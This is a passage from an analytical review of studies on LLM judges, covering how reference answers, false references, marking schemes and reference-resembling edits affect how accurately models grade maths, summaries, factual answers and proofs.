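- *k* be the share of items on which the judge already knows what a good answer is;
- *a* be its accuracy on those items;
- *g* be its accuracy on the rest, where it is mostly guessing;
- *r* be the probability that a reference is right.

A right reference raises accuracy on the unknown items from *g* to *a* and changes nothing on the known ones. A wrong reference leaves the judge with accuracy *b* on the unknown items and costs it *d* on the known ones. The total gain is then

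gain = (1 − *k*)[*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b* − *g*] − *k*(1 − *r*)*d*.

The first term is what the judge learns on items it didn't know, and the second is what wrong references cost it on items it did. With *a* = 0.9, *g* = 0.5, *b* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.2, the results for a weak and a strong judge are:

| Judge | No reference | 90% of references right | All references right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (*k* = 0.5) | 70.0% | 86.5% | 90.0% |
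| Strong (*k* = 0.92) | 86.8% | 87.8% | 90.0% |

The weak judge gains 16.5 points from references that are right 90% of the time, and the strong judge gains 1. If every reference is right, the weak judge gains 20 points and the strong judge gains 3.2. The strong judge's gain more than triples, mainly because wrong references no longer mislead it on items it would otherwise have got right.

The strong judge also needs more accurate references than the weak one. With these numbers, references help the weak judge if at least 43% of them are right. The strong judge needs at least 86% to be right, and below that it would do better with no reference. This fits the earlier finding that even Tulu-2-7B's answers helped a small Qwen judge but did almost nothing for Llama-3.1-70B.

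The model greatly overestimates how much a reference helps weak judges, which have the most to learn from a reference but are probably also the worst at using it. The six smallest real judges averaged 70.5% without a reference, almost the same as the model's weak judge, but they reached only 77.1% with RefEval, not the predicted 86.5%. In the model, a correct reference makes any judge as accurate on unfamiliar items as on familiar ones, at 90%. To reproduce the small judges' 6.6-point gain, their accuracy on unfamiliar items with a correct reference would have to be about 68%.

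The model also fails for references that the judge writes itself. If these are right only where the judge already knows the answer, its accuracy on known items doesn't change, and every unknown item comes with a wrong reference. The predicted gain is then (1 − *k*)(*b* − *g*), a loss of 5 points for the weak judge, but the open judges gained one point on average from their own references. References must therefore have some other effect too, such as getting the judge to apply what it knows, as the marking experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest.

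The value of *d* is uncertain too. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes judges that tend to rely on their own knowledge when a reference contradicts it. That tendency would make *d* small, but it would also stop a right reference from correcting a judge that is confidently wrong. For open-ended requests, such as the note to Sam, whether a judge "knows" a good answer and whether a reference is "right" are matters of degree that no single probability captures well.

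### Newer and stronger judges

The strongest judges that Shi and colleagues tested are GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind the leading models of 2026. Several more recent experiments use stronger judges, but on other kinds of task. Others don't use frontier models as judges. For instance, *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports that references improved all six judges in a test of whether software agents pass the right values to their tools, but its general-purpose judges have at most 27 billion parameters.

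*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked judges which of several images best met a named criterion, such as sharpness. The correct answer was the image that the researchers who published the comparison had claimed was best. Six judges were also tested with a reference image, such as the original input, and a question spelled out in full. With both changes, larger judges, including GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, became more accurate, while the smallest, Gemma-4-E4B, became less accurate. This is the opposite of the pattern for text. Small models may struggle with an extra image to compare, whereas a written reference is comparatively easy to use.

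*From Text to Voice* (2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro to grade voice assistants that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Both judges gave higher scores without a reference, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the assistants with either judge. The ranking of the assistants stayed broadly the same. References evidently still change the scores that strong judges give, though the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

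The clearest gain for a current frontier model comes from questions about a type of solar cell. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 answers from six systems, of which 20.4% were correct. Without reference answers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 32.5% of the systems' answers, and its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.62. The small judges did much worse. Qwen3-8B passed 62.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.11. A correct reference would therefore help the small judge most, but the frontier judge also needs one because it accepts many wrong answers to these questions.

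The gain depends on how much the judge knows about the particular task, and some information isn't available to any judge unless the prompt supplies it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges check claims against source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty claims and on sound claims) was between 0.565 and 0.587, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the source, it was between 0.775 and 0.795.

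All three judges gained about 0.2, so the document helped the stronger ones as much as the weaker ones. The same reasoning applies when a reference answer contains facts the judge can't get any other way, such as a clinic's local guidelines or a company's refund policy. In the model above, *k* is then low for every judge, and using a more capable one won't raise it much.

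## Tasks with one right answer and tasks with many

Giving a judge facts it lacks helps most when they settle the question, as a correct solution does for a maths problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. They counted a failure whenever GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. It failed in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when instructed to solve the problem before grading, and in 3 when given its own separately generated solution as a reference.

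GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misgraded, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Having it solve the problem first helped less than giving it a reference, because it could still see those answers and often repeated their mistakes in its own working. It wrote the reference without seeing them, an advantage that Lin and colleagues later measured on many more questions. With only ten questions, the gap between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance, though the drop from 14 to 3 is harder to attribute to chance. Krumdick and colleagues describe the references as unfiltered model output, so nobody had checked them for errors.

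### Short answers

*LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions with known answers, avoids LLM judges for hard maths and logic. When GPT-4 Turbo graded competition problems and logic puzzles without seeing the correct answers, it made too many errors for its grades to be useful. *LiveBench* treats it as obvious that a judge with the right answer would grade correctly.

Judges can make mistakes even when a task has one right answer. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) manually checked 100 judgements made against correct answers to maths problems. Gemma-2-27B was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o was too strict, with a false negative rate of 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a false positive rate of 4%. All the errors involved units. Even when the reference is a single number, the judge has to decide whether to accept "90" for "90 minutes".

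Answers in full sentences leave more room for disagreement. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) gave three judges a question, a reference and a model's answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took 100 questions from each of three datasets and compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three graduate students. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) reached 0.93 on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Badshah and Sajjad highlight two results, 0.78 and 0.74.

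The students also found TruthfulQA harder. They were unanimous on 82% to 86% of its answers, compared with 96% to 99% on HotpotQA, where the answers are usually short. The three judges were unanimous on 72% to 75% of TruthfulQA answers and 91% to 96% of HotpotQA answers. The judges also tended to be stricter than the students on TruthfulQA. For example, a majority of judges accepted 48% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, while a majority of students accepted 55%.

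These figures show that judges and people apply a reference in much the same way when the answer is short. They don't show how much the reference helped, because every judge had one. The students had it too, so a mistake in the reference could have led both groups to the same wrong verdict, which would still have counted as agreement.

Some factual questions have several right answers, so the developer must decide whether an incomplete answer is wrong. If someone asks who won the World Cup and the reference names both the men's and women's winners, an answer that names only the men's winner is true but incomplete. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) built 200 such answers from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and labelled them "partially supported".

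GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the omissions when it split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference. This procedure can't reveal an omission, because a claim missing from the answer is never checked. When GPT-4.1 instead split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer, it recognised 87%.

However, which method does better depends on how strict the labels are. Under the strict labels, an overall judgement with a rubric did better than checking the answer's claims. Zhang also labelled 60 items by hand to a looser standard, and under those labels checking the claims did slightly better. Sixty items labelled by one person are weak evidence about which method is best, but they show that the same reference can support two different verdicts on the same true answer.

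### Proofs

A proof has one conclusion but often several valid ways to reach it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two automatic graders. The one for short answers mainly matches formats. The one for proofs, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets a reference solution and marking guidelines. The main results still rely on human experts for grading because automatic grading of proofs is not yet accurate enough.

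*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of what a reference solution contributes. Experts marked each of 435 model-written proofs, for 145 competition problems, from 0 to 7. Six judges then marked the proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the average gap, in points, between the judge's mark and the expert's.

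| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference alone reduced the gap for every judge, by a third of a point on average. The marking scheme reduced it by almost a point. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the reference helped only o3, and by so little that it could be chance. Weak judges did not consistently benefit most from the reference. GPT-4o improved by 0.63 points and DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.11, although both were poor judges without help.

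The marking scheme had an unfair advantage, because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, its marks moved further from the experts'. But a scheme also shows how many points each step is worth, which a solution does not. Judges often get this wrong. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with experts on students' work, the most common cause of large disagreements was how severe an error was, which accounted for about 41% of the cases examined.

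Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the marking schemes by reading the reference solutions to each problem and listing what should earn or lose marks. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. So the reference solutions were useful, but more useful after another step had identified which parts mattered. One scheme gives full marks for a lemma proved with either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, so a judge using that scheme has no reason to mark down a student who chose the less familiar method.

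Without a solution or scheme, judges mainly overrated bad proofs. On average, o3 gave 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved 0 to 2. Ma and colleagues think that a judge without these aids can't tell how much progress a failed proof makes. A page of correct algebra, for example, may look like substantial progress to a judge that doesn't know the hard part comes later.

A newer study found a smaller benefit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 48 flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The study measured the models' agreement with the experts using a version of kappa that penalises large gaps more heavily. Providing both a reference solution and a marking scheme raised agreement by an average of 0.06. No model exceeded 0.53 with neither, and all the models in the main test stayed below 0.70 with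 both. Two experts reached 0.76.

Ospanov and colleagues always added the solution and the scheme together, so we can't tell from their result what each contributes. The test should also have favoured the reference, because they made the flawed proofs by planting errors in the reference solution, and a judge could in principle find those errors by comparing the two. But some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without either the solution or the scheme. Ospanov and colleagues report that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up.

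*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an LLM grader sometimes gave a student a lower mark because their approach differed from the instructor's solution. On the quality of solutions, the LLM grader agreed with graduate teaching assistants 67% of the time, compared with 87% for undergraduate assistants. This gap also had other causes, including the LLM grader's stricter standard for what counts as a major error.

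A developer can instruct the judge to accept other valid approaches, but not every judge can follow that instruction well. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, o3 marked most accurately with such a flexible instruction. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini did better when told to apply the marking scheme literally, probably because they gave too much credit under the flexible instruction.

Another option is to choose a reference that takes the same approach as the answer. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online forum and used a model to group them by approach. The grader finds the group closest to the proof, breaks a solution from that group into steps, distributes seven points among the steps and then marks the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues report that this worked clearly better than a single prompt with no reference. However, the procedure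 differs from the single prompt in several ways at once, and it depends on someone having already published a proof with a similar approach. It is also hard to apply to essays, where the number of good approaches has no obvious limit.

### Gains on the five preference sets

The effect of the task is harder to see on chatbot answers. The table breaks down the results of Shi and colleagues' main experiment. It compares RefEval with Ref-Free, which is the most similar prompt without a reference, and with the reference-free prompt that did best on each set.

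| Set | Ref-Free | RefEval | Gain over Ref-Free | Gain over the best reference-free prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 83.4% | 86.8% | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 67.8% | 74.9% | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |
| MT-Bench | 70.9% | 76.7% | 5.8 points | 0.2 points |
| InstruSum | 71.0% | 74.5% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| HREF | 75.4% | 82.7% | 7.3 points | 5.4 points |

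The 5.8-point gain on MT-Bench almost disappears when measured against the better baseline, the HREF prompt without a reference, which already scored 76.5%. On LLMBar-Adversarial, the gain halves when measured against Prepair, a method in which the judge lists each answer's faults before comparing them. Prepair reached 71.5% without a reference.

HREF has the largest gain in both columns. Its tasks range from classification and extraction, where there may be only one right label or phrase, to free writing, where many answers are good. The average doesn't show which tasks benefited, so we can't tell from it whether references help more when a task has one right answer. MT-Bench is just as mixed, with both mathematics and roleplay.

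InstruSum is the most uniform of the five sets, because all its answers are summaries. RefEval gained 3.5 points on it over each baseline. This gain is close to the margin of sampling error for a set this size, but it suggests that a reference summary helped these judges choose between two summaries, even though neither had to match it.

### Finding errors in summaries and answers

References had the opposite effect when a judge had to find false sentences in summaries. Kumar and colleagues also tested human-written reference summaries in their study comparing judges with and without source documents. They used FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 320 faulty sentences and 312 correct ones.

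| What the judge saw beside the summary | Faulty sentences found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| News article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The 95% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) Given only the summary, the judge did little better than guessing. The reference didn't help, and the small fall to 0.552 may be due to chance. The article raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2, almost entirely because the judge flagged fewer correct sentences.

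Giving the judge the reference as well as the article undid most of that improvement. The judge accepted 69% of correct sentences with the article alone but only 30% when it also had the reference. Two further runs with both texts gave almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.619 and 0.627.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the false alarms to facts that a reference summary leaves out. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed a bridge, that firefighters rescued two people and that the local school will reopen on Monday. The reference mentions the bridge and the rescue, while the model's summary mentions the bridge and the school. The sentence about the school is true, but a judge that checks it only against the reference will flag it as unsupported.

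A small formula shows why this matters less for questions with one answer. Let *c* be the share of true statements in an answer that the reference also contains, and let *u* be the probability that the judge treats a missing statement as an error. The share of true statements it wrongly flags for this reason is

(1 − *c*)*u*.

In an invented example where the reference contains half of the true statements and the judge objects to 80% of those it can't find, the judge will flag 40% of the true statements. If the question asks for a single date and the reference gives it, *c* is close to 1 and there are almost no false alarms. The formula implies that a developer can reduce false alarms by using a reference that covers more or by telling the judge that a missing statement may still be true.

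The formula doesn't explain why the judge flagged sentences that the article in the same prompt clearly supported. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on comparing the two short summaries because that is easier than searching a long article for the relevant passage. They did not test this interpretation separately.

A separate experiment on answers based on retrieved documents fits the idea that judges flag whatever their evidence doesn't cover. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9 when judges were given a source from another question, and fell to 7.5 when they were given the right one. A reference summary is about the right event, but it is no more useful than an unrelated document for judging a sentence it doesn't cover.

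The reference answer helped the judge on questions with one right answer. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of correct and made-up answers from HaluEval, a dataset for detecting invented information. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer being judged. It rose to 0.852 with the passage containing the relevant facts, to 0.919 with the reference answer, and to about 0.90 with both.

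Part of the reference's advantage over the passage arises because correct answers in this test repeat the reference. The judge can accept them by matching the words, and it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of them. A fairer comparison is the share of made-up answers it caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage. The 0.645 baseline also makes both aids look more helpful than they are. In a related test, removing the question from the prompt raised balanced accuracy by 0.145, apparently because the judge had been using the question to guess the answer itself, often wrongly. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

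These experiments measure error detection, not pairwise preference, so they don't contradict the gain on InstruSum. A judge that looks for errors has to decide whether each sentence is acceptable. When it compares two summaries, both will usually contain true facts that the reference omits, so if the judge distrusts those facts, it marks down both summaries. The reference misleads the judge only if it makes the better summary look worse than the other. This could still happen with RefEval, which discourages content beyond the reference, particularly when one summary is more complete.

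The FRANK result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries, in an unreviewed company preprint. The judge answered three times, and Kumar and colleagues counted an error as reported if any of the three replies mentioned it, which makes false alarms more common. They also used a small language model to decide whether each complaint referred to a labelled sentence. A stricter method based on quoted words ranked the judge with only the reference and the judge with nothing in the same order.

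Kumar and colleagues recorded each prediction before running the experiment it covered. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 got the direction right. Both predictions about FRANK references held, but the researchers made the one about combining the reference and the article after seeing that the reference alone didn't help. The HaluEval test of references was exploratory, and they made no prediction for it. The records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check them.

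### Harmlessness, refusals and sycophancy

None of these experiments tests whether references help a judge recognise harmful answers, unnecessary refusals or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their study "largely neglects safety". They expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt, but did not test this.

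The closest evidence comes from Zhang's tests on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Judges with a reference were right on 93% to 98.5% of answers. Half of the answers were exact copies of the reference, which made the test easy, and the rest contradicted it. The result suggests that a judge with the right fact can usually reject a popular falsehood, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a model is being honest about what it knows.

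Some cases of sycophancy resemble these factual questions. If a user insists on a false claim and the reference corrects it, the judge has good reason to reject an answer that agrees with the user. Praise for a bad poem is also sycophantic, but it has no single correct alternative, because honest feedback could focus on the rhythm, the imagery or the ending.

Refusals can cause the same problem. One good answer to a question about mixing cleaning products might decline to give a recipe and explain the danger, while another might list which products to keep apart. If the reference is a refusal, a judge that marks down anything not in the reference could reject the list, even though it is more useful, much as the judge in the news experiment rejected true sentences that the reference left out.

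## When the reference is wrong, ignored or followed too closely

A judge can misuse a reference by overriding it and grading from its own knowledge, or by relying on it so heavily that it rewards bad answers for resembling it and rejects good ones that differ from it. The judge that flagged true sentences because a reference summary left them out made the second error. Which error a judge makes seems to depend largely on whether it already has its own answer.

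### Grading against a false reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether 13 judges would follow false references. They used about 1,000 factual questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and about 450 from FreshQA. Each question had a true answer and a false one, and GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer to match the true answer and another to match the false one. For example, one question asks what Iceland is made up of, and its true answer is volcanoes and its false answer is glaciers.

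The judge's prompt calls the reference the "gold target" and asks for a grade against it. If the reference is "glaciers", the judge should accept the sentence about glaciers and reject the one about volcanoes, whatever it knows about Iceland. Every judge graded both candidates against both references. The accuracy gap is

gap = accuracy with true references − accuracy with false references.

A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero, while one that knew every answer and ignored the reference would score 100% with true references and 0% with false ones, a gap of 100 points.

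Lee and colleagues made the false references in two main ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* becomes Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. A plausible swap uses a believable mistake written by GPT-5, such as the glaciers. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, a science question set, where most judges did worst. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts on each kind of candidate when the reference was false.

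| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted false answers that matched the reference | Rejected true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
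| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

(For Qwen-3-30B-think, the last two columns average 84.5%, slightly less than the reported 85.2%.)

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would give, because it rejected most answers, whether true or false. The last two columns show that it rejected 86% of the false answers that matched the reference and almost as many of the true answers that contradicted it. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which almost no answer could do when the reference was false. Qwen-2.5-72B relied more on its own knowledge and accepted most of the true answers. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most answers that agreed with either the reference or the facts.

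Plausible mistakes caused much smaller drops. On SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%. Lee and colleagues think absurd references cause larger drops because they conflict more strongly with the information stored in the judge model. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, most judges lost less than 2 points to plausible swaps, perhaps because one person's name fits such a question about as well as another's.

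A small gap doesn't always mean that a judge follows the reference well. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 9.2 points for plausible mistakes on SciQ, but its accuracy was just 73.2% even with the true references. With the right answer in the prompt, it still accepted more than half of the plausible false answers.

### Size, reasoning and prior knowledge

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are no less vulnerable, but their evidence supports this only when capability means model size. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 30.4 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 23.7 for the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B.

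But the conclusion doesn't fit GPT-5, which lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight combinations of question set and swap. Qwen-3-30B-think, a version trained to reason before it answers, lost at most 13.8 points, while the ordinary Qwen-3-30B lost up to 49.3. Reasoning wasn't enough by itself, because Qwen-3-4B-think still lost 40 points on SciQ. Size and reasoning together seem to matter more than either one alone. GPT-5 differs from the other judges in too many ways to show what made it so consistent, but it was the newest model in the test, and its results give little reason to expect large drops from later frontier models on questions like these.

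Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer. To test this, they took questions that a judge answered incorrectly and used its wrong answer as the false reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost vanished. The judges could evidently compare a candidate with a false reference when the reference matched their own answer.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on these questions the true reference also contradicts the judge's own answer. If judges resisted every reference that contradicted them, accuracy should have been lower with the true references, and the gap should have been negative. A gap near zero suggests that the judges followed both references about equally well, perhaps because they were unsure of the answers they had got wrong.

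Two further results suggest that the strength of the judge's belief matters. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. Judges may therefore accept a reference that updates an old fact more readily than these experiments with false science answers suggest.

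### Changing the prompt

Lee and colleagues tested several changes to the prompt with GPT-4o as the judge. The simplest was to add an instruction to grade by the reference even if it differed from the judge's own knowledge. This reduced the gap for random swaps by roughly a third on all four sets, for example from 48.7 to 34.1 points on SciQ, but made little difference for plausible swaps. Adding worked examples that included false references didn't help consistently.

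Asking for written reasoning reduced the gap for plausible mistakes on every set, including a drop from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA, but increased the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge appealed to its own knowledge. For example, when the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then failed the candidate that had named Russell.

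Writing out its reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to act on its objections to absurd references. Qwen-3-30B-think also reasons first, but it mostly did not act on such objections. Asking a judge to explain its verdict is therefore a poor substitute for using a judge trained to reason. Prompt wording can also make the problem much worse. With a grading prompt from earlier research, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ rose to 74.3 points.

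### When overriding the reference is useful

A judge is wrong to override the reference when the reference defines the right answer. For example, a company's refund policy is whatever the company has decided, even if most shops do something else. The same applies to facts that have changed since the judge's training. Lee and colleagues had such cases in mind, and they prompt the judge to grade against the given target.

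But some references are wrong by accident, and then the developer would prefer a verdict that fits the facts. The published results can show how much overriding helps. Every verdict that follows a false reference in this test is wrong about the facts, and every verdict that departs from it is right. Let *e* be the share of references that are false, *T* the judge's accuracy with true references and *F* its accuracy with false ones. The share of verdicts that fit the facts is then

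(1 − *e*)*T* + *e*(1 − *F*).

Accidental errors in references are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps than the random ones. If 5% of references were false, the results for plausible swaps on SciQ imply that GPT-4o's verdicts would be factually correct 95.3% of the time and GPT-5's 94.5%. GPT-4o overrides false references far more often than GPT-5, but its accuracy would be less than a percentage point higher.

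The gain is small partly because false references are rare in this example, and partly because GPT-4o rarely accepts a true answer that contradicts a false reference. When a plausible reference was false, GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the false answers that matched it, but it also rejected 94% of the true answers.

A judge that overrides false references can also be less accurate when the references are right. Qwen-2.5-72B overrode plausible mistakes more often than GPT-4o did, but it was only 84.7% accurate with true references, compared with 99.2% for Qwen-3-30B-think. By the formula, Qwen-2.5-72B's verdicts would match the facts more often than Qwen-3-30B-think's only if more than about 35% of the references were false. A developer whose references are that poor should correct them before worrying about the judge.

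All these calculations assume that half of the candidate answers are correct and half repeat the same mistake as the false reference, though real mistakes vary more. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, so their results don't show whether a judge would override a poor reference for a story or a summary.

### Following a wrong value

*Judges Follow the Reference* reports the opposite failure in judges that check the work of software agents. Such a judge might have to decide whether an agent proposed the right vehicle ID for a car-rental tool. In 257 cases, the researchers put the correct value in a list with seven wrong ones and showed the judge only the first 1,000 characters of the list. In one version, the correct value was within that limit, and in the other it was cut off while one of the wrong values remained visible.

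The researchers measured AUROC, here the percentage chance that a judge gives a correct value a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50. Four judges had AUROCs of 92 to 100 when they could see the correct entry and 40 to 49 when it was hidden. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the wrong entry they could see, their AUROCs were 27 to 40, so they usually preferred the wrong value.

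In another test, the researchers took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the agent's earlier work and added the text surrounding each one to the prompt. This text showed that the value existed but not that it was the right one to use. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

These judges probably followed wrong values so readily because nothing in their training contradicted them. Training can teach a model that Bing Russell isn't in the jungle, but not which ID a rental company gave to a car in Perth. FreshQA showed a smaller difference of the same kind between stable and fast-changing facts. If this explanation is right, a false reference does the most damage on topics the judge's training covered least, which is also where a correct reference is most valuable. References for private or local information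 therefore need more careful checking than references for textbook science.

### Rewarding resemblance to the reference

A correct reference can still mislead a judge that gives too much weight to an answer's resemblance to it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In format bias, the judge favours answers that share superficial features with the reference, such as structure or key words. In solution fixation, it favours answers that share the reference's method or content and penalises valid alternatives.

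In the example of the note to Sam, suppose someone adds "so that the children can sleep" to the long answer B, which still leaves out the hour. B is now closer to the reference in content but follows the instruction no better. A judge that raises B's mark shows solution fixation. If the edit had only copied the reference's opening, "Hi Sam, would you mind", the higher mark would show format bias.

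Li and colleagues made edits of this kind, starting with 1,056 pairs of answers to 12 kinds of task. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references, and GPT-4o-mini edited the worse answer in each pair to resemble the reference, for instance by replacing two or three terms and copying how the reference introduced its points. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini not to change the facts or reasoning.

On the original pairs, a reference increased the accuracy of all six judges, by between 0.6 and 4.7 points. On the edited pairs, it generally reduced accuracy, by 1.0 point for o4-mini, 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-R1. But most of the drop in accuracy from the edits occurred even without a reference in the prompt. Without one, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 72.3% on the original pairs to 64.3% on the edited pairs. Some of the edits may have improved the worse answer enough to make the label wrong.

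Reasoning models may be no more vulnerable than general ones, although Li and colleagues conclude from the losses on the edited pairs that they are. Between the original and edited pairs, the effect of the reference fell by 6.4 points for DeepSeek-V3, a general model (from +4.7 to −1.7), and by 5.1 points for DeepSeek-R1, the related reasoning model (from +0.6 to −4.5). R1 lost more on the edited pairs mainly because the reference had helped it so little on the original pairs.

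A second test covers 400 answers to harder tasks. The references are official solutions to olympiad problems, highly ranked stories, and dialogue from books for a role-playing task. DeepSeek-R1 extracted either the style or the main content of each reference and worked it into the answer. It was told to keep the errors in the mathematical solutions. In mathematics, an edit succeeded if a judge that had located the error in the original solution could no longer locate it after the edit. In the other two tasks, an edit succeeded if the score rose by a set amount.

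The table gives three success rates for each judge and task. The first measures how often the verdict changed when the answer was not edited. The second is for edits that copy style, and the third is for edits that copy content.

| Judge | Mathematics | Role-play | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 / 55 / 48% | 15 / 12 / 10% | 4 / 12 / 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27 / 40 / 44% | 15 / 14 / 22% | 15 / 19 / 45% |
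| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 11 / 27 / 47% | 15 / 33 / 45% | 19 / 28 / 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15 / 31 / 41% | 4 / 12 / 17% | 7 / 20 / 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 8 / 32 / 36% | 13 / 30 / 43% | 8 / 22 / 53% |

The mathematics results are the most convincing because each error has a known location, so it is clear whether the judge found it. GPT-4o-mini missed 55% of the errors when the solution was edited to copy the style of the official one, compared with 8% when it was unedited. Li and colleagues suggest that judges treat formal phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality.

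Reasoning models did clearly worse in role-play. Content edits succeeded 45% of the time with QwQ-32B and 22% with Qwen2.5-32B, and the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 was even larger. In mathematics, the raw rates for reasoning and general models were similar, but the reasoning models changed fewer verdicts on unedited answers. The edits themselves therefore had a somewhat larger effect on these models than the raw rates suggest.

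However, the role-play results are hard to interpret as a bias. Under the marking criteria for that task, the judge must deduct points when a character's reactions differ from those in the original dialogue. An edit that adds events from the original may therefore deserve a higher mark, and a model that follows instructions closely will give it one. In one explanation, QwQ-32B compares a conversation from *The Hunger Games* with the original line by line and marks Katniss down for talking too much. This is close to what the criteria require, though Li and colleagues cite it as excessive reliance on the reference.

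Creative writing has a similar problem. In one example, the edit gives a nameless landlord a name and turns a curious traveller into a troubled woman with a blank journal. QwQ-32B raised the story's mark from 5.19 to 6.81. Li and colleagues argue that the changes spoil the story's ambiguity, but another reader might prefer a more definite character. Human marks for both versions would help show whether the judge was wrong.

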